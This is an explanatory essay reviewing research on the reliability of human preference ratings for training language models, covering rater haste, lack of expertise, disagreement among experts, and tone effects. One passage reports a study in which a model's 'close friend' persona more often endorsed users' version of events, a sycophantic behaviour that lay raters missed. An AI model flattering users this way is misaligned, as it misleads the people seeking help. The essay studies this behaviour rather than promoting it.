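Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a good example of what a developer can document about its raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. A vendor hired the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Raters were instructed to give their personal opinions rather than apply a rubric, and to take their time. The researchers publish the instructions in full.

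Every rater first completed ten practice tasks, each a conversation of several turns. About 9% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for instance, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. They also held back each group of 500 raters until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests.

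These tests alone would not have caught every careless rater. Someone who clicked at random would pass a quarter of them, and only 9% of tasks were tests. As a second check, raters had to explain their choices in writing, and trained auditors graded a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. A group could proceed only if at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality.

During the main collection, the researchers asked raters to explain 28% of the ratings in writing and continued the audits. They removed raters who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to have used AI. In all, they removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks, or about one for every ten who took part.

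Zhang and colleagues report that the dataset Anthropic released with its 2022 project has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt. The number of conversations per rater is unknown. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

The checks suit a dataset meant to record what different people prefer. They can show that a rater read the answers and had a reason for choosing one, but they don't test whether the reason is true. The researchers excluded physical health, politics and misinformation when they generated prompts, so factual knowledge mattered less than it does for many real questions. A rater could pass every attention test, write a thoughtful explanation and still prefer an answer that gives the wrong dose of lisinopril.

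## What does a short time limit do to accuracy?

Two 400-word answers take three minutes and twenty seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a typical pace for adults reading English silently. A rater who votes after one minute has had time to read less than a third of the text, so they have to skim, and they have no time to think about the answers or check facts.

Careful comparison takes much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult queries, and just picking the better one took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. People often judge text much faster than this. *Hear Me Out* (2023), which concerns crowdsourced judgments of search results, cites an earlier study in which people spent about 10 seconds on a document of 100 words and about 25 seconds on one of 1,000 words. Reading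 every word of the longer document in that time would mean reading about 2,400 words a minute.

Skimming may still be good enough for some judgments. People make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off, but each extra second helps less than the one before. In *Feedback and Timing in a Crowdsourcing Game* (2016), players who had two seconds to respond gave 16.2 correct answers on average, those with four seconds gave 17.8, and those with ten seconds or unlimited time gave 19.3. So a time limit reduces accuracy only if it is shorter than the task requires. One minute might be plenty for comparing two short jokes but far too little for two legal memos.

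Raters can also hurry when nobody makes them. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for settling for the first option that seems acceptable instead of looking for the best one. A rater satisfices by reading only the first paragraph of each answer and choosing the better written one, which makes financial sense for someone who earns a fixed fee per task. *DxHF* (2025), which proposes a new interface for comparing long answers, notes that some crowdworkers give feedback carefully while others rush. A longer time limit would do little to improve the accuracy of those who rush by choice.

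In some studies of haste, researchers set the pace and measured its effect on accuracy. In others, they recorded how long raters chose to take, which makes it harder to tell whether haste caused the errors.

### When researchers set the pace

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Wen and colleagues later used this dataset for their reading questions, including the one about open access.

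Each question has four options, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Mechanical Turk workers did timed and untimed versions of the task. In the timed version, they could study the question and options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. After it disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose an answer. In the untimed version, they read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took most of an hour.

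Timed workers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% for untimed workers. The gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in ability, because both groups came from the same pool of 45 people, who had passed a reading test that 103 other applicants failed. The timed workers were also still trying, since they got 83.8% on extra questions that a quick search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line.

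However, the gap is this large partly because question writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that most timed workers missed and most untimed workers got right. The untimed workers' answers also helped determine the gold labels, which inflates their score a little, although new readers scored similarly in a separate check (93.5% by majority vote). Timed workers also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, which Pang and colleagues attribute to better search strategies.

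Forty seconds for several thousand words is also a much stricter limit than one minute for two chatbot answers. The experiment is good evidence that haste alone can nearly halve the accuracy of capable readers, but we can't infer from it how much accuracy a typical rater loses.

Smaller changes to a limit may make little difference. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), crowdworkers answered questions about texts that they had no time to read in full, sometimes with short extracts and written arguments to help them. When the researchers raised the limit from 60 to 90 seconds for half of the questions, accuracy rose very slightly. They then compared 90 seconds with 120, and the extra time helped most when workers had only the text. Thirty more seconds probably make little difference to someone who would need many minutes to read the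 text properly.

Some judgments can still be accurate when raters are extremely rushed. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The workers reacted about 0.4 seconds late on average, after other images had replaced the dog. The researchers therefore showed each worker the images in a different random order. A statistical model then combined five workers' responses, allowing for the delay, to estimate which images had prompted the key presses.

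For comparison, three workers labeled the same kinds of images at their own pace, taking 1.7 seconds per image. Precision, the share of selected images that belonged in the category, was 97% with both methods. Recall, the share of all the right images that the workers found, was 81% with the fast method and 96% with the slow one. The five fast workers together spent half a second on each image, while the three slower workers spent 5.1 seconds. With ten fast workers, recall also reached 96%, in a fifth of the working time of the slow method.

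The method also worked for some text. Workers who had two seconds per article, for articles averaging 105 words, identified those about a given topic, such as housing, with 95% precision. Workers who set their own pace took 14 seconds per article and achieved 96%. The time limit again lowered recall, from 94% to 81%. The similar precision is less surprising given that Krishna and colleagues chose the speed for each task by accelerating the stream until precision began to drop. They also told workers to expect mistakes, whereas platforms usually punish mistakes.

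The failures are more relevant to chatbot answers. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to react to images without a dog, recall at the same speed was 31%, compared with 94% for images with one. They had to slow the stream to half a second per image to raise recall to 90%. Unusual examples made up 72% of the images workers missed. A person can recognise a typical dog at a glance but has to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one.

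Raters, too, can probably judge some qualities of an answer faster than others. They can see at a glance that it is polite, well organised and about the right subject. To notice that it omits a warning about a drug, they have to read all of it and know what should be there. Krishna and colleagues did not test this, and their method of averaging out mistakes depends on knowing what kinds of mistakes fast workers make.

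### When raters set their own pace

Many vendors' time targets push contractors to hurry, but workers on Mechanical Turk have more freedom to choose their speed. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) examined how they use that freedom. The researchers took 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt, for 20 cents per story. Three English teachers rated the same stories on the same scales for a flat $125 each.

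Mechanical Turk's records can overstate how long workers spend on a task, because workers often accept several tasks at once in different browser tabs and do them one after another while the clock runs on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. By this measure, one worker averaged 22 seconds per story, compared with 360 in Mechanical Turk's records, and spent 13 seconds or less on half of the stories. The fastest teacher took about four times as long.

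Reading 150 words at 240 words a minute takes about 38 seconds. Karpinska and colleagues therefore tried removing every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds, which they describe as a low bar. This removed about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Stricter entry requirements barely helped, as the filter still removed 35% of the ratings from workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. The researchers also reviewed 45 earlier papers that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate text, and only one reported how long workers actually took.

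Removing the fast workers changed some results considerably. On one of the three days when workers rated the human-written stories, the mean coherence rating rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Grammar rose from 3.86 to 4.04, while relevance and likability hardly changed. That day's ratings were unusually poor, with workers agreeing with one another no more than chance would predict. The filter may therefore have had more to correct than usual.

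The workers also had trouble telling the two kinds of story apart. The table gives mean scores, with a range for each test that the researchers repeated on three days.

| Raters | Author | Coherence | Relevance | Likability | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | Human | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.37 to 3.73 | 3.86 to 4.00 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.94 |
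| Workers, both stories side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.83 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 | 3.82 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | Human | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 | 4.50 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 4.56 |

On some days, workers who saw one story at a time rated GPT-2's stories about as highly as the human ones. The teachers rated GPT-2 much lower on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handled well. New workers who saw both stories together also rated GPT-2 clearly lower. They had the same qualifications and got 35 cents per pair, slightly less per story than before, so neither better pay nor stricter screening explains the improvement. Karpinska and colleagues think that seeing both stories gave workers a better sense of the scale. This supports the use of pairwise comparisons in RLHF.

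Time also doesn't fully explain why the teachers did better. They spent 69.8 seconds on a human story and 87.3 on a GPT-2 story, partly because they tried to work out what confusing passages were meant to say. The workers' corrected averages were longer, at 135.3 and 91.5 seconds. These figures are unreliable, since some workers wait and then submit a batch of tasks in quick succession, but they suggest that a minority of slow workers can raise an average enough to hide many fast ones. The teachers had also each rated hundreds of stories, and said they needed 10 to 20 before their scores settled, whereas most workers rated only one or two.

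The 40-second filter has a similar problem as evidence, because it removed fast workers but did not make anyone slow down. People who spend 13 seconds on a story may also care less about the task or read English less well, and might have given much the same ratings after a full minute.

### Is a fast rating a bad rating?

*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found no simple rule for telling from a rater's working time which ratings to trust, which suggests that haste is not the main cause of poor ratings. Workers who took longer were more accurate on some items and less accurate on others, and on some items time made no difference. Much depended on the difficulty of the item. In one task, workers judged whether a web address matched a name. An address ending in "Switzerland" was easy to match to Switzerland, but one ending in a string of random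 characters took more work. Accuracy was lowest among the very fastest and the very slowest responses, perhaps because the fastest workers were careless and the slowest were confused or distracted.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use response times to measure the strength of raters' preferences. An ordinary pairwise comparison records only the winner. Earlier research suggests that people decide more quickly when they have a strong preference, so response times could in principle show how much better the winner was. The researchers trained reward models to give a wider gap in scores to comparisons that a rater had made faster, measuring speed only against the same rater's other comparisons of texts of similar length. They used the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 raters judged pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgments per pair.

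Response times were almost useless for judging the strength of a preference. Reward models trained with them predicted the majority's choice on new pairs 72.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for models trained with a random order instead. Agreement among the four raters was a better guide. Reward models that used it scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2, a separate test, than models trained with the standard method.

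Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were misleading because they included other work, such as explaining the choice. They also tested whether time indicates how strong a preference is, not whether it is correct. Their result is still a reason for caution about cleaning up a dataset by deleting the fastest votes. A quick vote may come from a careless rater or from a careful one who faced an easy choice, so deleting it could remove some of the best labels along with the worst.

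Other studies have found that fairly quick ratings can be useful. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) asked crowdworkers which of two search results was more relevant. They made each choice faster than they could grade a single result, yet agreed with trained judges about as often as trained judges agree with one another. Their choices were also consistent in over 90% of cases, in that they preferred A to C when they preferred A to B and B to C.

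In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds across raters. The researchers kept the ratings of one especially fast rater, an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Removing those ratings would have changed win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. This is reassuring about that dataset, but one rater among several can rarely change an average by much, and an experienced reader may lose less accuracy by going fast than a typical crowdworker would.

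Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for quick crowd ratings in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and then writes an answer based on them. The researchers hired 420 workers through Prolific to compare pairs of answers of around 250 words, half written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each pair, workers answered seven questions, including which answer was easier to follow, covered more aspects of the topic, and was better overall.

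Workers took 25 minutes on average to judge 15 pairs, which is 100 seconds per pair, or 14 seconds for each question. Reading both answers at 240 words a minute would take about 125 seconds, so the average worker must have read quickly or skimmed. The researchers rejected anyone who finished in under ten minutes, or 40 seconds per pair. The paper's overview gives the time per judgment as about 0.6 minutes, but this appears to be a slip, because 0.6 is the number of pairs judged per minute.

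At first the workers agreed poorly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gienapp and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. Leaving out pairs on which the workers mostly failed to reach a majority raised it to 0.48. They consider the resulting labels reliable and note that these levels of agreement match or exceed those in earlier research.

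Some of this improvement is automatic. The model estimates competence largely from how well a worker's answers fit with everyone else's, so removing the least competent workers was bound to increase agreement, as was removing the pairs that divided workers. But when three members of the research team judged 30 of the difficult pairs, they hardly agreed with one another either, so the answers in those pairs were probably too similar for anyone to tell apart. Agreement was about the same in the first and second halves of the workers' sessions, which suggests that fatigue wasn't a major problem.

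None of the seven questions covered factual correctness, which Gienapp and colleagues left out because judging it would require comparing the answers in depth with the sources. Their results therefore support using quick ratings for coverage, style and clarity, but don't show whether workers would have caught a false claim in 100 seconds.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly give raters either a short limit or a long one, such as one minute or ten, to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers, then check their choices against gold labels. None of the studies above did this. Pang and colleagues came closest, but their workers answered exam questions instead of choosing between two answers, and they earned a larger bonus for each correct answer without the time limit (50 cents instead of 20). Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for reading-comprehension questions and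 ten for programs, but did not compare a short limit with a long one on the same task.

There is therefore little causal evidence on how time limits affect preference ratings. A one-minute limit very plausibly makes raters miss errors in long answers, given how much accuracy the QuALITY workers lost, but we can't tell from these studies how many errors in a real rating project are due to haste. The effect is probably small when the difference between two answers is obvious at a glance, and large when it depends on a detail deep in the text.

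Anyone running the test would also have to make sure raters used the extra time. Workers on Mechanical Turk already leave tasks open in other tabs, so if ten minutes were compulsory, they could wait ten minutes and then glance at the task for 13 seconds.

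## What do raters without expertise miss?

Extra time helps only raters who know how to use it. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

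Each question has four options. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, their accuracy is k + 0.25(1 - k). On that assumption, the non-experts knew 12% of the answers and the experts knew 53%.

The gap is so large partly because the writers wanted questions that a web search couldn't answer. A patient novice may do as well as a specialist on questions that a search can answer, but half an hour of searching is a poor substitute for expertise when a question requires it.

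A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right still has to choose one, and can go by fluency, tone and apparent effort. These are reasonable clues when people write the answers, since someone who knows a subject usually writes about it more easily. They are much less informative when a language model writes the answers, because models write fluently about almost everything.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts evaluated AI answers to questions about research papers, and five of them raised the problem of plausible but incorrect statements that would mislead non-experts. In one example from the project, a model asked to compare older and newer studies offered generic contrasts and missed the advance in method that the research paper was about. Someone who hadn't read that paper would have little reason to suspect the answer.

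### What untrained raters look at

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to guess whether short texts came from a person or a language model. Each worker read five stories, local news articles or recipes, most of them cut off soon after 100 words. Workers guessed correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from GPT-3, a larger successor. They were about equally confident with both models, choosing "definitely" for roughly half of their answers. The researchers had already rejected people who gave vague or copied explanations, so obvious cheating doesn't explain the result.

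GPT-3's recipes might have been as good as the human ones, so workers who couldn't tell them apart didn't necessarily misjudge their quality. The workers' explanations are more relevant to rating. Clark and colleagues categorised the reasons in 150 of them and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, while 25% concerned what the text meant. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. Workers also cited the same feature, such as spelling mistakes, as evidence for opposite conclusions. One wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Another, reading a GPT-3 story about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, thought a machine wouldn't understand such a character.

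The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and to distrust grammar and style as clues, and reached 52% accuracy. A second group practised on three texts, seeing the right answer and an explanation after each, and reached 55%, the only statistically significant improvement. A third group practised on pairs of human and machine texts and reached 53%.

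Practising on single texts raised the share of workers' reasons that concerned content from 25% to 50%. The workers had evidently learned to look at the content, but they were only slightly better at interpreting it.

Longer experience with language models can make people much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people who often used language models for writing and asked them to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by humans or by models, some of them much newer. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong about only one article. Individuals probably did less well, since a majority of five will usually beat a single capable rater. The raters had become experts through their own use of the models, without special training or feedback.

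Raters' own claims of expertise are a weaker guide to their accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a text was singular or plural. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students of English. The platform's description of English-language expertise probably didn't make clear that the researchers wanted linguists.

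### Mistakes behind a fluent translation

Translation is a good test of expertise because a translation can read well and still get the original wrong. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, on the same scale from 0 to 6. The translations were from English to German and from Chinese to English, with ten sets in each direction, including two or three by people.

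Six other professionals per direction then marked individual errors. A minor error usually added one point, a major one five, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25, so lower totals are better. The table shows some results for Chinese to English, with ranks out of ten in brackets.

| Translation | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
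| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The professionals rated both human translations clearly above every machine translation. The crowdworkers saw little difference between human and machine translations. They gave their highest score to a machine that the professionals ranked seventh, but its lead over Human A was only 0.02 points, too small to show that they preferred it.

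The error points suggest why. On average, the machine translations lost 1.5 times as many points as the human translations for accuracy, but only 1.1 times as many for fluency. A rater who judged mainly by how the English read would therefore have seen little difference between them.

Crowdworkers did better on English to German, where they ranked two human translations first, as the professionals did. In both directions they also agreed with the professionals about the worst system. But they scored the best and worst English-to-German translations only 0.46 points apart, while the professionals scored them 1.84 points apart.

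Crowdworkers also undervalued a third human translation into German, whose translators had paraphrased as freely as possible. They ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. If so, a developer who relied on crowdworkers' scores would steer its system away from paraphrasing, a skill that good translators have.

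Each passage got three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd, which gave the professionals an advantage besides expertise. The extra ratings probably matter little for the overall scores, which average well over a thousand passages per system.

Earlier studies supported using crowdworkers to judge translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those studies tested older systems, and that their findings may not hold for stronger ones. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but as these become rarer, more of the remaining mistakes are ones that only a bilingual reader can find. Reiter (2021), commenting on the work of Freitag and colleagues, argues that researchers should use cheap human evaluations only when they know that the results correlate with those of careful ones.

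### Errors that anyone could check

Raters can also struggle when they have all the information they need. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave crowdworkers texts that language models had written from data such as weather forecasts, phone specifications and football results. The workers had to highlight each error and assign it to one of six categories, including "contradictory", "misleading" and "not checkable". They had passed a qualification task and spent about 129 seconds on each text, which averaged 118 words.

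The researchers re-examined 108 of the highlighted errors and judged 45.3% of the annotations correct. In another 16%, the workers had found a real problem but chosen the wrong category, and 4% were partly correct. The researchers rejected 29% outright and couldn't decide about the rest. So roughly two thirds of the annotations pointed to a real problem in the text, although fewer than half were fully correct.

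The check covered only errors that workers had marked, so it could not show how many they missed. The researchers also relied on their own reading of the categories and did not have a second person repeat each judgment. Some of the disagreement may come from vague categories, since one reader can consider a rounded number "misleading" while another finds it acceptable.

The workers probably lacked practice with the categories and the patience to compare each sentence with the data. None of these texts required a degree in meteorology, so a developer who hired weather forecasters might not have got much better labels.

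### Is an expert's taste better?

Good prose has no answer key, but trained readers may notice things that others don't. The English teachers who disagreed with Karpinska and colleagues' crowdworkers are one example. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger comparison. In that study, 28 writers from leading US master's programs in creative writing and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

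The writers and the general readers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of passages from AI models that had received only instructions and examples. The AI's win rate, converted from the paper's odds ratios, was about 27% among the writers and 57% among the general readers. The writers also thought the AI was worse at imitating the author's style (29%), while the general readers were evenly split (51%).

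The writers agreed with one another moderately well about quality (a kappa of 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because tastes differ. But the general readers leaned towards the AI overall, so their choices were not just noise. Unlike the general readers, the writers tended to mark down passages that AI-detection software identified as machine-made, partly because of their clichés.

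The general readers were not clearly wrong about quality. They are closer to the book-buying public, whose tastes matter to a company that wants to sell stories, and the writers may have favored the kind of prose their programs teach. The case for expertise is stronger on style, because readers could compare both passages with a sample of the author's real work.

The two groups also worked under different conditions. The writers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded general readers who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison, but even a minute is too short to read two full-length passages properly. Both groups had to explain their choices, which should have discouraged random clicking.

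When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model further on each author's complete works, the writers and general readers no longer disagreed over the winner. The AI's win rate for quality rose to 58% among the writers and 70% among the general readers, and for style to 74% and 80%. Relying on general readers alone would still have exaggerated the AI's lead in quality.

### Recognising good support

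Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how well crowdworkers judge empathy in written replies. They took 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person described a problem and another responded. Each dataset had its own list of questions for raters, 21 in all, such as whether the response dismissed the person's emotions. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper, gave 3,150 ratings, and the researchers compared these with 2,844 from crowdworkers.

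They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd's rating and the median expert rating. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but the individual results support 0.33.) The table shows some questions on which the crowd did badly, followed by three on which it did well.

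| What raters judged | Experts with one another | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Is relevant to the conversation | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.35 |

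Warmth, relevance and clarity are easy to see on the page, and the crowd judged them about as the experts did. Practical advice is an exception, although it seems just as visible.

The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give credit for good intentions, while experts judge only the effect of the words.

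Up to an hour of training with feedback didn't remove the gap between crowdworkers and experts. On whether a response explored the person's feelings, the crowdworkers who had received this training for one of the datasets agreed with the experts less (0.51) than the experts agreed with one another (0.76).

On the six questions where Kumar and colleagues could make the comparison, people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowd's ratings (median agreement 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Questions such as whether a reply "would make the discloser feel understood" are about the support-seeker's own feelings, so that person's report is arguably the gold label. By that standard, the experts did worse than the crowd. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd and the support-seekers may have given high ratings out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement.

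People can also feel supported without receiving good support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default, but the friend more often endorsed the user's version of events, for instance by agreeing about who was to blame, while the therapist more often offered another way to see the situation.

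Lay raters found the personas similarly helpful, so a developer who relied on helpfulness ratings wouldn't have noticed the difference in endorsement. When the researchers asked directly about endorsement, the lay raters' majority vote caught only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. It was correct on 86% of the replies without endorsement, so the main problem was missed cases. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since the user may be right about who is to blame, and the study didn't follow users to see whether it harmed them.

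Both studies found that LLM judges agreed with experts more closely than lay raters did, although Kumar and colleagues had given their models expert-scored examples. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which covers 20 datasets, found instead that models' ratings on graded scales correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. They averaged over different datasets, so the tasks could also explain some of the difference.

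### When experts disagree

Many labels don't need an expert. Hiring specialists would mostly add cost for the simple language tasks that Snow and colleagues tested, or for the pictures of dogs in Krishna and colleagues' experiment.

Experts do better than non-experts on harder questions, but they are still wrong often enough that a single expert's opinion isn't a gold label. The specialists who tried the GPQA questions got about a third of them wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a 2022 study of whether texts were factually consistent with their sources. The researchers in that study rechecked 80 examples that all three of the best automatic methods seemed to have misjudged, and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them. These were unusually difficult cases, so the error rate in the whole dataset would have been lower.

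More expertise may not help when experts differ about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions and a detailed scoring guide with eight criteria. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and least about ADHD.

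The psychiatrists' ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common such disagreements are, but it shows that professional training doesn't guarantee a shared standard.

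Researchers can make expert scores more stable by averaging more of them. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions on five measures. On four of them, reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single expert and about 0.8 for averaged ratings. The higher figures are only a rough guide to how reliable each session's average score was, because the group of eight to ten experts varied between sessions. On the fifth measure, reliability was 0.03 for a single expert and 0.30 for averaged ratings, perhaps because the simulated clients were so compliant that the skill being rated rarely came up.

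A stable average is useful if the experts are all estimating the same thing. If one psychiatrist wants a chatbot to direct a suicidal user to emergency services at once and another wants it to keep the person talking, the average may correspond to a reply that neither thinks is right. The developer then has to choose one approach instead of relying on the average.

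## What sways raters apart from the quality of the answer?

A confident tone, greater length, tidy formatting and agreement with the user can all raise an answer's ratings. Good answers often have these features, so a correlation with high ratings doesn't show that a feature misled raters. The more informative studies change one feature while keeping the rest of the answer as similar as possible, or check raters' verdicts against more careful judgments.

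### Confidence

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added a hidden instruction about style to most requests. One instruction was to answer authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". The others asked for a cautious and uncertain answer, for simple language, or for long words and technical terms.

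Crowdworkers from Prolific, who couldn't see these instructions, checked 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error. One was inconsistency, or misrepresenting information in the prompt, as when a summary changes a detail of the article. The researchers also checked 300 of these answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

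| Style instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers in every style, so tone was not the only reason they missed errors. But an assertive tone made them miss more. The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers marked fewer.

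Haste probably contributed. Crowdworkers had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers of a pair, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

The exact figures are less certain than they look. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only a couple of answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

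Tone affected overall scores as well. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Cautious answers scored lowest, while assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers written without a style instruction. Some cautious answers deserved their low scores. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin.

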